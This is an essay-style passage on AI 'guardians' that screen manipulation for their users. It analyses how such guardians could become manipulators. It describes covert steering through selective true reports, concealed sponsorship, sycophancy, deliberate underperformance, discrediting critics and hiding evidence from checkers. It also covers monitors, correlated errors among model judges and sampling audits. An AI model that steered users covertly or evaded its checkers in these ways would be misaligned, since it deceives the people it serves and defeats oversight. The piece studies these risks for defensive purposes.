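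A harder case is a message that uses no manipulative method. A man's son died at home some years ago. An estranged relative now writes to him, explaining calmly and correctly why the son would have lived if his father had called an ambulance an hour earlier. The letter would devastate him, but a filter that targets methods would let it through. If the guardian withholds the letter out of kindness, it decides what he will believe about his son's death. It can't easily ask him either, because asking "Do you want to read a letter about how your son died?" would reveal that there is something to know.

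By the definition of manipulation used so far, the letter isn't manipulative, even if the relative meant it to hurt. A guardian against manipulation should therefore deliver it, unless the man has said beforehand that he doesn't want to receive such things. If the relative had timed the letter to arrive late at night on the anniversary of the death, the guardian might hold it until morning, as with the bookmaker's offer to the gambler. A wider duty to prevent distress could justify withholding the letter altogether, but it would also justify hiding a husband's affair from his wife, or a fatal error in a theory from the scientist who has spent 30 years on it.

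The conditions work better together than separately. The trustee knows that half of the proposals with no report have a hidden flaw, so if she could also recover what her guardian withheld, she would have an excellent reason to look. A guardian that targeted only methods would never have withheld plain, true reports from her or from the woman with the ten reports. It would also have let the recall notice reach the anxious woman, but only by overriding her instructions.

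### Filters people choose for themselves

People may want filters that break several of these conditions. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes how this could divide a society. Highly persuasive AI would let ideologies win and keep followers more reliably, which would favour the ideologies that try hardest to spread. People would then worry that a rival group's AI might persuade them or their children, and would allow in only content that matched what they already believed. Each family's filter might be a reasonable precaution, given what the other groups were doing. But in the extreme case the groups would become almost completely isolated, forming what Barnes calls "ideological clades" (a clade is a branch of an evolutionary tree). They would struggle to cooperate, and nobody outside a group could correct its moral mistakes.

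This is a pessimistic scenario, and Barnes thinks people have probably exaggerated the effects of existing social media. Her optimistic scenario also contains filters. Most people in it use a browser extension that removes content unless it comes from a certified human or an AI certified as truthful. The certified AIs tend to report what different groups think instead of deciding between them, so most people are fairly happy with the standard.

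Barnes thinks there is probably a point after which whoever controls the persuasive systems could take over any attempt to certify truthful ones. Filters that people adopt before then could protect them. This is a reason to build guardians early, even though guardians could also help divide people.

How easily people could leave such a protected world depends on how it keeps others out. Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles, where people don't hear some relevant voices, perhaps by accident, from echo chambers, where people may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Belonging to an echo chamber also involves holding beliefs that support this distrust. He thinks that simply showing people what they have missed can burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber.

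An echo chamber can turn criticism into support. Nguyen gives the example of a cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group, and that outsiders will therefore deny that the ghosts exist. When outsiders deny it, the leader's prediction comes true and his followers trust him more. Nguyen takes this analysis from the philosopher Endre Begby, who calls the tactic evidential pre-emption.

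A blocking guardian that withholds outside views tends to create a bubble. A biased advisory guardian could create an echo chamber through its warnings about whom to trust, though it seems safer because it blocks nothing. Suppose the woman with the ten reports reads all of them, but her guardian has convinced her that opponents of the bypass would say such things whether or not they were true. The five opposing reports then no longer change her odds, but the five supporting ones still do, bringing them to 32 to 1, or a probability of 97%. She ends up more convinced than she was when the guardian secretly withheld three reports.

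The guardian might be able to do this without lying, by accurately mentioning every past mistake by the opponents and none by the supporters. An unbiased guardian could have a milder effect of the same kind, since the warden's false alarms put some people off good advice.

But distrust of outsiders is sometimes justified. Nguyen notes that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to think that most people around them were corrupt and untrustworthy. Similarly, a guardian that warned someone about nearly everyone they met could be right if nearly everyone was trying to cheat them. The warnings are justified only if they match how reliable each source is, and someone who has heard only the warnings can't easily check this.

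People's own choices can also make them overconfident. Nguyen describes someone who believes in the Paleo diet and picks advisers because they believe in it too. Their agreement is very little evidence that the diet works, because he chose them for it. A person who asks a guardian to find "sensible" commentators could easily make the same mistake without noticing, especially if months pass before they see that the commentators all agree with them.

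Nguyen acknowledges several studies finding that most people see media from across the political spectrum. He argues this is evidence against bubbles but not against echo chambers, since people can read the other side's news and believe none of it. The studies do suggest that today's filters have not cut many people off completely, but a personal guardian that screened every message could isolate them much more thoroughly.

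Even a bubble may be harder to leave than Nguyen suggests. Pollock (2024), in *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance*, argues that people inside one may lack the background they need to understand anyone outside it. In her example, "There is milk in the fridge" could mean that there is enough for a coffee or that someone has spilled some and not cleaned it up. Friends rarely misunderstand each other this way, but strangers online share much less background and have fewer chances to clear up a misunderstanding. Someone whose guardian had screened out a political dispute for two years might recover a withheld post and not understand the names and allusions that filled it. Pollock concludes that people can expand their bubbles but never escape them. This is a reason for guardians to let through outside material steadily instead of relying on people to look for it later.

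### Adding context instead of withholding

A guardian could also leave every message in place and annotate it. Forethought proposes a tool called rhetoric highlighting, which would mark misleading passages wherever people read or write. It first splits a text into its explicit and implied claims, and fetches the relevant parts of any works the text cites. Classifiers then check for problems such as loaded language, selective quotation, buried assumptions and misleading statistics. The tool estimates how serious each problem is and selects which to show. The reader sees a faint underline for a minor problem or a coloured highlight for a particular kind of manipulation, and can hover over the mark for a one-line explanation. Writers could also use the tool to check their drafts.

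The cost depends on how thorough the tool is. Forethought assumes someone reads 600 sentences in an hour, and that checking each sentence takes five calls to a language model, of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per call. An hour's reading would then use three million tokens, which in December 2025 would have cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars. At those prices, the tool would make sense mainly for important decisions or for texts with many readers, who could share the cost. Prices have been falling quickly, though.

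People can overrule a highlight, as they can any warning. The woman could have read the three reports against the bypass and decided that their highlights were unfair. But highlighting leaves her with just as much to read, and she would still see any message that works on people even when they know what it is doing.

Added context also influences people, as Smith and colleagues' labels did. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search pages on disputed public issues, some with an AI summary and some without. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw one moved towards its position in their attitudes, intentions and policy support.

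A guardian also has to choose what to add context to. If it highlights all the loaded language in reports against the bypass but only half of it in reports in favour, each highlight may be accurate, but the guardian is being as selective as it could have been in choosing which reports to show. Barnes describes how this might happen without anyone planning it. Under public pressure to fight false news, companies attach automated "context" to posts and adjust it according to how well it changes readers' minds. They end up running a persuasion system whose goals come from whichever experts and authorities they rely on.

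Community notes, which began on the social network X, guard against this because a note appears only if a large share of readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. Users write the notes to correct a post or add background. Forethought would extend the system to the whole web. AI would write the notes and predict which ones readers will approve of, and real readers' reactions would serve as a check. Forethought estimates a cost of one to ten cents for a short post, which is trivial for anything with thousands of readers.

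A guardian could use a similar rule and prefer context that people on both sides of a question accept. The rule wouldn't help with a private conversation that only one person sees, such as a chat with an AI companion. It also requires readers who disagree with one another, and the preacher's congregation would no longer include such readers.

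## How a guardian could become a manipulator

When a question has good evidence on both sides, a guardian AI can lead its user to either answer by choosing which true reports to show. It might come to favour one answer because of its maker's commercial interests, pressure from a government, an attack, training that rewards approval, goals of its own, or an effort to steer people for their own good.

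### The maker's interests

Gwern argues that general-purpose chatbots already serve their owners rather than their users. He thinks the owners have an incentive to extract money from people through advertisements and subscriptions while racing to replace them. An argument about incentives doesn't show how chatbots actually behave, but the sums involved are growing. ChatGPT began carrying advertisements in February 2026. By the end of August they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and in October they ran in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

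OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Its *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026) ("Testing ads in ChatGPT") explains that the company labels ads, separates them from the answer and keeps them away from topics such as health and politics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system chooses the ads and another writes the replies. For advertisers to influence a guardian's answers, its maker would have to break a promise like this or never make one.

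In an experiment for *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep from a real catalogue. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
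| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chance alone would give 20%, so hiding the persuasion cut the chatbot's effect by about half. But when the persuasion was hidden, only 14.6% of the people the chatbot was steering noticed any bias. The people being steered were also about as willing as anyone else to keep their book when offered a dollar for it.

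Books are a mild case, since a sponsored book may be as good as any other. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on a choice where the sponsored option was clearly worse for the user. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and its instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much. They recommended it 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poorer.

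In a second test, the customer asked for a particular flight and the models could mention a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found that the models concealed the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. They found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, so a rule against lying would not have caught the concealment.

Better technology may not reduce the temptation to manipulate. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI platforms, points out that the ability that makes an assistant useful can also make its advertising more valuable.

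A guardian funded by subscriptions, as Gwern's would be, has no sponsors to please. But its maker still profits when customers stay, and people are more likely to keep paying for protection if they feel threatened. The maker therefore has an incentive to make them feel threatened, as a burglar alarm company does. The guardian's frequent warnings would look like diligence, and after several years users would find it hard to leave, because a new guardian would have to learn about them from scratch.

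### Pressure from governments

A government can influence a guardian that someone else built. *Risks from AI persuasion* gives an early precedent from China, where the chatbots XiaoBing and BabyQ went offline in 2017 to be changed so that they would stop criticising the Communist Party.

Democracies might use gentler methods. Even in the essay's middle scenario, Western governments require AI assistants to pass on official guidance about elections and about which sources to trust. Telling people where to vote is harmless, but a guardian could use the list of trusted sources to decide whom to warn people about. A government could then turn people away from a foreign broadcaster or an opposition newspaper by getting it removed from the list, without having to ban it.

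In the same scenario, authoritarian governments mostly keep their chatbots away from controversial subjects. They filter what people read and use the bots to gently influence opinion on less central issues. This seems more plausible than crude propaganda, which people recognise and mock. But there is little evidence that governments do it with AI. Barnes cites one study of 2016 data that found no automation in Chinese state propaganda.

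Governments may also want the records a guardian keeps on its users. Gwern worries about an American legal doctrine that weakens people's privacy rights over information they give to a company. A state with access to those records could learn who is wavering in their political views and which arguments have moved them before.

### Attackers

Someone who took over a popular guardian would reach everyone it protects at once, whereas a fraudster normally has to fool people one at a time. The attacker would also have a record of what each person fears and whom they trust.

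Attackers may not need much skill. Gwern mentions hackers who got into well-known Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI for access, and others who obtained customer data from Apple and Meta with forged legal requests. He also notes that a successful attack on a chatbot can be repeated, because the model learns nothing from it. Personal guardians that train continually would differ from one another, which might make an attack harder to repeat, but they would probably still share a starting model and a source of updates.

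Attackers could target a guardian's updates. Gwern gives the example of XZ Utils, a small program that many other systems rely on. A volunteer using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of its maintainer, then added a backdoor. Gwern wants guardians to run on tamper-proof servers with encrypted connections. This would stop outsiders from reading the data, but it would not stop an attacker who had become one of the guardian's trusted developers.

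The attacker could do a lot of damage without making the guardian say anything, just by adding one dishonest broker to its list of safe senders. When the broker wrote to the retired man about an investment, his guardian would stay silent, and he would take the silence as a good sign.

### Training on approval

Developers often train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot may learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when it should correct them.

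Recent evidence suggests that people's preference for agreeable answers is weaker than many feared. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices. In the first, people chose the more agreeable answer 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 8.6 points in the second collection and only 1.5 in the third, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. But in the second collection, the gap rose to 23.4 points when users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on testing AI, similarly concludes that training on preferences doesn't always increase sycophancy, but does when the comparisons reward agreement.

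Personalisation is a bigger concern for guardians. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph description of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 to 21.4 points and by 7 on average. A description of somebody else made little difference. The users were invented, and the effect shrank when a long conversation separated the description from the question. But a personal guardian needs information about its user, so leaving out the description isn't a solution.

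The models were also most sycophantic towards people who seemed least willing to hear disagreement. When given no description of the user, they inappropriately agreed with 34% of these people's claims, compared with 14% of claims from people who seemed open to correction.

People may not like an honest guardian. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model different instructions and tested whether it would keep its correct answers when a user pressed it to change them. It was 82% accurate when told to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions (the default), and 9% when told to agree and flatter. About 400 people then discussed policy or worked on emails with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the default. The flattering version got about the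 same ratings as the default.

Suppose the retired man can rate his guardian's messages. He gives a thumbs down whenever it questions his chatbot friend, and a thumbs up when it says his daughter is putting unfair pressure on him to end the friendship. If the guardian learns from these ratings, it will learn to defend the friendship against his daughter's objections, and he will be very satisfied with it.

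More serious harm is possible. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, describes reports of people whose delusions grew over long conversations with chatbots. When some of these people expressed doubt or fear about what was happening, the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting an ordinary explanation.

### Goals of its own

Even a well-meaning maker can't directly give a guardian the goal of protecting people. It can only reward behaviour that looks like protection, and the guardian may learn to pursue something slightly different. For example, if the maker scores guardians on how rarely their users fall for manipulation, a guardian could score well by making its user distrust everyone, since a person who listens to nobody is hard to manipulate.

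A guardian might also do its job badly on purpose. For example, if its user lobbied for a tobacco company, it might object to his work and choose not to warn him about a few manipulative messages. An outside observer would find it hard to tell this from ordinary mistakes.

This route is the most speculative, because nobody has yet run a guardian long enough to find out what goals it would acquire. It is also the route that the maker's good intentions do the least to prevent.

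### Steering people for their own good

Suppose a nurse is thinking of leaving her job to open a bakery. Her guardian predicts, perhaps correctly, that the bakery will fail. It holds back a landlord's offer of a shop until the weekend, when she will be tired, and puts an article about bankrupt cafés at the top of her morning reading. The guardian is manipulating her, even though it says nothing false and nobody profits, because it is exploiting her tiredness instead of giving her reasons. An honest guardian would tell her that it expects the bakery to fail, and why.

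Gwern's principle of mental sovereignty is meant to stop a guardian from becoming a manipulator. He also objects to making a guardian bland to protect its maker's reputation, because he thinks it should be free to be as rude or heretical as its owner.

Good values can produce bad instructions. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for the value of social harmony, the rules rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on rules for 20 such values. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the rules favoured the values and 36.9% when they favoured the opposites. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked values they expected to cause problems. Still, sycophancy came with values such as supportiveness and empathy, although nobody had asked for it.

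Human moderators have made this kind of error too. *Risks from AI persuasion* criticises Facebook for removing posts which suggested that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The aim was to protect people from a conspiracy theory, but whether the virus came from a laboratory was a legitimate question. Paternalism may be harder to stop than greed, because the people responsible can defend it with a clear conscience.

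### Why a corrupted guardian is worse than a salesman

A corrupted guardian can discredit warnings about itself. If a newspaper reports that the guardian is biased, the guardian can flag the article as manipulative. The user will probably believe this, since the guardian's purpose is to identify manipulation. A manipulative salesman's rivals, or his customers' friends, may also warn the customers about him, but he would sound defensive if he called every critic a manipulator.

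The guardian can also hide evidence against itself. A blocking guardian could withhold the newspaper's article. An advisory guardian that also writes summaries could mention the article but leave out its most damaging paragraph.

And it has plenty of time. The chatbot that hid its persuasion in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues had only one conversation in which to sell a book. A guardian can accept a much weaker effect each day. Suppose someone gives a claim odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, and each week the guardian's selection of news raises those odds by 5%. After one week the person's belief is 20.8%, a change nobody would notice. After a year the odds are

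0.25 × 1.05⁵² ≈ 3.2

or about 76%. The calculation assumes that nothing pushes the other way and that the effect doesn't fade. In experiments the effects of a single conversation did fade, but a guardian would be there every morning to renew them.

### The thousandth question

*Risks from AI persuasion* describes an "assistant bot" that people trust on questions they can't check because it is right about the ones they can. Such a bot would be very well placed to manipulate its users, who also become locked in to the product. In the essay's pessimistic scenario, companies deliberately work on making these assistants seem trustworthy.

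Suppose a woman's guardian has correctly answered 999 everyday questions, such as when her train leaves, which tax form she needs and whether an email really came from her bank. Her thousandth question is how to vote in a referendum on a law that would force the makers of guardians to open their systems to inspectors.

A guardian could manipulate a voter without lying to her. It could give her an accurate summary of a proposed law, with the cost to small businesses in the first line and the reason for inspections in the last. It could correctly describe a leaflet from the law's supporters as emotional and not comment on an equally emotional leaflet from its opponents. She might then vote against the law and feel that she had thought it through.

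The 999 correct answers should not have reassured her. Say she had originally thought there was a 10% chance that the maker would shade answers about its own regulation. An honest guardian would get all 999 everyday questions right, but so would one that shaded only the thousandth:

P(999 right, if honest) / P(999 right, if it shades only the vote) = 1

A loyal guardian and a disloyal one would produce the same record, so she can't use the record to work out which she has. She should still think there is a 10% chance that hers is disloyal. The everyday answers are good evidence that the guardian is competent but not that it is loyal, though she could easily take them as evidence of both.

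Accuracy tests would also miss the problem. The guardian would score 99.9% even if its answer about the law were false, and 100% if every statement in that answer were true. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) similarly found that having chatbots work advertisements into their replies lowered their scores on some standard tests by only about 2%.

This could change the result of the referendum. Suppose 52% of voters support the law, and the 30% of voters who use the guardian support it at the same rate. Supporters who use the guardian are then 15.6% of all voters (0.30 × 0.52). If one in seven of them changed sides, support would fall to 49.8% and the law would fail.

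One in seven may be too many to expect. The studies of propaganda and misinformation that Barnes mentions found effects of around one or two percentage points of the vote. Two points among 30% of voters is 0.6 points overall, which would decide only a very close referendum. But most of those studies involved little exposure, such as a few minutes of television a week, so their results may be a poor guide to the effect of something people consult all day.

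A company might deliberately turn a guardian into a manipulator. In one pessimistic scenario, firms respond to the threat of regulation by having companion bots say they are afraid of being modified or shut down. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model's political answers could depend on which party has paid or on its owners' views.

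A guardian could also become a manipulator without anyone planning it. In 2021 a reader of Barnes's essay asked GPT-3, an early language model, five times about a bill to limit persuasion by chatbots. It supported the bill twice, opposed it twice and gave one confused answer. One of its objections was that the bill could limit GPT-3's own intelligence. The reader suggested that what chatbots later say about such bills would depend on which answers earned a reward. If people who heard the objections kept their subscriptions slightly longer, a system trained to retain subscribers could learn to object every time.

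### Reasons to worry less

A company that sells protection from manipulation would seriously damage its reputation if customers caught it manipulating them. Current advertising practice in AI assistants is fairly cautious. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that AI assistants mostly show clearly labelled advertisements, and that no publicly documented system auctions places inside the text of an answer. OpenAI says its advertisements have not affected consumers' trust in ChatGPT.

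Reputation works well as a check on guardians when customers can find out that they were badly advised. Someone whose guardian recommends a flight at twice the going price will eventually see the cheaper one. Reputation works less well for a referendum, because voters have no similar way to discover that they were steered. Steady trust figures wouldn't show that a company was honest, since a company that steered people without their noticing would have steady figures too. Reputation can also reward the wrong qualities, as the poor ratings for the accurate assistant in Naveed and Fain's study suggest.

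Competition should also help, because providers differ widely. In the flight test by Wu and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive sponsored flight 83% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus 28% of the time. A customer who knew this could pick the better one, though even Claude nearly always concealed the sponsorship when it mentioned a sponsored flight. Rival providers would also have good reason to expose each other's hidden advertisers.

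Competing makers would have much less reason to expose each other's bias when a referendum is about regulating guardians, because the law would apply to all of them. Competition also doesn't protect users from a government order that binds every provider, and it may make flattery worse if people move to whichever guardian agrees with them. It also depends on people being able to switch, and someone who would lose four years of accumulated advice by switching might tolerate a lot of bias before doing so.

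Users can sometimes defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request from the user removed the effect of sponsorship in all 12 models it tested, though this didn't work for harmful products. That is encouraging for shopping, where the user knows that the table should include price and quality. But a woman who asked her guardian for a table of arguments about the new law would get the arguments the guardian chose, and she might not know which ones were missing.

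The strongest reason for optimism is probably that bias is hard to hide from millions of people. Several employees usually have to know about deliberate bias, and one of them may talk. Outsiders can also find it by opening test accounts and comparing the answers. If an honest guardian would mention the case for inspections first in 55% of its answers and a biased one does so in 50%, about 1,600 answers from each would normally be enough to detect the difference.

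This should catch a bias that affects everyone, including one that arose during training without anyone knowing. It is much less likely to catch a guardian that slants its answers only for people who have told it, over months of conversation, that they haven't decided how to vote.

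## Who could check a guardian

An inspector with a few test accounts would probably miss a guardian that slants its answers only for undecided voters. Another AI could read far more of the guardian's conversations and look for patterns that no person would notice. But people would then depend on that AI being honest and competent, so something would have to check it too.

### The regress argument

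This worry amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. Anything that can protect people from superhuman persuasion can also manipulate them.
2. Only a checker at least as capable as the guardian can tell whether it is manipulating them.
3. A checker that capable could mislead people about the guardian, so it needs a checker of its own.

If all three are true, people will have to trust the last checker no matter how many they add.

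The Roman poet Juvenal wrote about husbands who post guards to keep their wives faithful, and asked who would guard the guards. About five centuries earlier, Plato had been more trusting. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that the guardians of the city must never get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

In *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel lecture in economics, Hurwicz (2007) grants that giving every guard a guard would require an endless chain, and remarks that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". One of his answers is to arrange the guards in a circle so that each is watched. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Hurwicz points out that this works only if being watched makes a guard honest. It would fail if the three guards agreed to split the treasure.

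Hurwicz puts more weight on people outside the circle. Voters can throw out supervisors who tolerate corrupt officials, so he treats voters as the top-level guardians. Some officials are honest by conviction, and ambition can also lead officials to enforce the rules. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who did the same with theirs. Senior judicial officials ended this with a sting operation, which helped their own careers. In his view, enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them, and that doesn't require an incorruptible person at the top.

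### Checkers weaker than the guardian

The second premise is the easiest to doubt. A mediocre chess player can't match a grandmaster, but can see when the grandmaster makes an illegal move. Similarly, a checker can recognise some manipulation without being able to produce it. This may partly explain why a weak warden stopped nearly as much manipulation as a strong one.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models acting as companies' chat assistants in 540 everyday decisions. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then told it to sell the other one. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times. After the researchers added one sentence to its instructions, it recommended the voucher and gave the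 customer's lack of money as the reason. Twelve of the 15 models exploited customers' distress or money worries in this way.

The researchers then trained small language models to tell these replies from ordinary sales talk. The best one was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did slightly better on replies from GPT and Gemini models, although it had trained only on replies from other models. The right training mattered more than general ability for this task, since large general-purpose models with no special training were right at most 62% of the time on average.

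These results call for caution because the assistants weren't trying to fool the detector, and a disloyal guardian might. The detector also did worst with vulnerable customers, who most need it. It missed up to 30% of the exploitation aimed at them, compared with at most 16% for customers who had said they were calm, well off, well informed or well supported. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting someone and exploiting them may use many of the same words.

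However, a guardian can manipulate someone without breaking any rules, just as a grandmaster can win using only legal moves. If it leads a woman to a view on the bypass by choosing which true reports she sees, a detector would find nothing wrong in any single message. A checker would need to know what she wasn't shown, so its access to the guardian's records would matter more than its intelligence.

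### A guardian with less power

The small detector is also a counterexample to the first premise. It offers some protection, but it only outputs a number for each message, so it can't flatter anyone or argue for anything.

Hurwicz mentions car parks with devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. These devices do the job without a guard, so nobody has to check the guard. A guardian could have limits of this kind, enforced by a simple program that it can't alter. For example, the program might let the guardian choose from five fixed warnings but not block or write anything.

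Such a guardian could still steer someone by warning them about honest advisers, but it would be much easier to audit. An inspector could count the entries in a short list of senders and warnings instead of interpreting two years of conversation. If the guardian had put warnings on 40% of the messages from supporters of a new law and 10% of those from equally honest opponents, the bias would be obvious.

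Limiting a guardian to fixed notices weakens its protection. In the warden simulations, manipulators did much better when a fixed notice replaced the warden's explanations. The retired man might need to hear exactly why his chatbot friend's investment is a bad idea, but a guardian that can explain this well can also argue well for something false.

### Guardians that check one another

Someone who wants a powerful guardian could instead have several, from different makers, and follow Hurwicz's idea of a circle. Each would read the person's messages and also the other guardians' advice. Suppose there are three, and each misses 20% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share that all three miss is

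0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. Now suppose that they have a shared blind spot, a kind of manipulation that they all miss for the same reason, and that it covers 10% of attacks. Each guardian still misses 20% overall, so it must miss one-ninth of the other 90%. The share that all three miss is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

or slightly over 10%, more than twelve times as many. Seven more guardians with the same blind spot would bring this down only to 10.0%. A single extra guardian without the blind spot would halve it to about 5%, even if it missed half of all attacks.

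The result also depends on how the person combines the guardians' verdicts. In the table, each guardian wrongly flags 5% of honest messages, independently of the others.

| | Attacks missed if failures are independent | Attacks missed with the shared blind spot | Honest messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guardian | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Three, and one alarm is enough | 0.8% | 10.1% | 14.3% |
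| Three, and two must agree | 10.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |

Acting on any alarm catches the most attacks but nearly triples the false alarms. A majority vote almost eliminates false alarms but loses half of the extra protection if failures are independent, and about 30% of it with the shared blind spot.

These figures overstate the guardians' protection in one respect, because attackers choose their methods. Once attackers find the blind spot, they will use it for far more than 10% of their attacks. If they used it for every attack, having three guardians would be no better than having none.

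### How alike the errors of different models are

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set, which covered more models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Accurate models agreed on their errors more than inaccurate ones did, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. This is a problem for guardians because people will want the most capable ones.

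More recent models seem no better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three rival companies, and each was right more than 90% of the time. But they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the correlation:

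*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

So three opinions contained about as much independent evidence as one and a half. The formula measures how much evidence the votes contain, and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. Using models from different companies made little difference. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models.

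A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%, but that answer usually lost the vote when most of the others were wrong. A guardian that notices what the rest have missed would be outvoted in the same way.

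Mixing strong and weak models is more promising. When Hossain and colleagues added five small, freely available models to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, because the small models made different mistakes. They also made more mistakes, and the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. An old, cheap second guardian might still be worth buying for someone who treats any alarm as a reason to look more closely.

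People could also choose guardians that write differently from one another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the answers of 38 models to open-ended questions, as a zip program would. If compressing two models' answers together saves a lot of space, the answers share many patterns. The researchers corrected this measure for how often each character appears. The pairs with the least in common shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the pairs with the most in common. The overall relationship was modest but went in the same direction in all ten tests.

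None of these experiments measured whether models overlook the same manipulation, but Jiang and colleagues found one way that could easily happen. Each customer in their study disclosed one of four vulnerabilities: distress, money trouble, ignorance of the subject or having nobody to ask. Detectors trained on three of these were clearly worse at spotting exploitation of the fourth. There are only a few public collections of manipulative conversations, so rival makers may well train their guardians on the same ones, leaving the guardians with the same gaps.

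Judges can share a blind spot even when their votes have a low correlation. In another of Hossain and colleagues' tests, a group of judges failed together on certain examples. The correlation between their votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made them look more independent, but their majority decisions became less reliable. The researchers recommend checking judges against a small set of examples with trusted answers. For guardians, that would mean planting known attacks and seeing which ones every guardian misses.

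### When the person's own judgement may have changed

Hurwicz's top-level guardians are voters, and the usual last check on any service is its users' judgement. The owner of a treasure can count the coins, however clever the guards are. But if a guardian AI has changed what someone believes and whom they trust, they have to assess it with judgement it may have altered. They may sincerely report that it has served them well even if it hasn't.

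The simplest check that might still work is for people to write down their views before they adopt a guardian. The woman whose guardian advised her on the referendum might find a note from two years earlier in which she strongly supported inspections of powerful companies. She would need to keep the note somewhere the guardian can't edit, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. From the note she would learn that she had changed her mind, but not why, and she may have had good reasons. It would help more if she had also written down what ought to change her mind, such as "I would oppose inspections if they had put small firms out of business elsewhere." She could then check, without the guardian, whether that had happened.

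Comparing the guardian's users with other people can separate its influence from everything else that happened in those two years. A maker could give the guardian to a randomly chosen half of its new customers at once and to the other half six months later. If, by then, the two groups' views differed by more than chance would explain, the guardian caused the difference. As with the test accounts, about 1,600 people in each group would normally be enough to detect a difference of five percentage points on an evenly divided question, but detecting a difference of two points would take about 10,000 in each group.

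Comparing people who already use different guardians is cheaper but gives much weaker evidence, because they chose those guardians. People who want stern advice will buy a stern guardian, and they would have differed from their neighbours even without it. Neither method would work once a central guardian protected everyone, because there would be no one to compare them with.

Random sampling is one way to check what a guardian hides. A separate program could let one message in 50 go straight to the person, without telling the guardian which ones. If the guardian tried to withhold 60 honest reports on a subject in a year, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. But about one in 50 real attacks would get through as well. The program could send the samples to a human reviewer instead, but then the person would have to let a stranger read some of their messages.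 A clever guardian could also defeat the sampling by persuading the person in advance that such reports come from liars.

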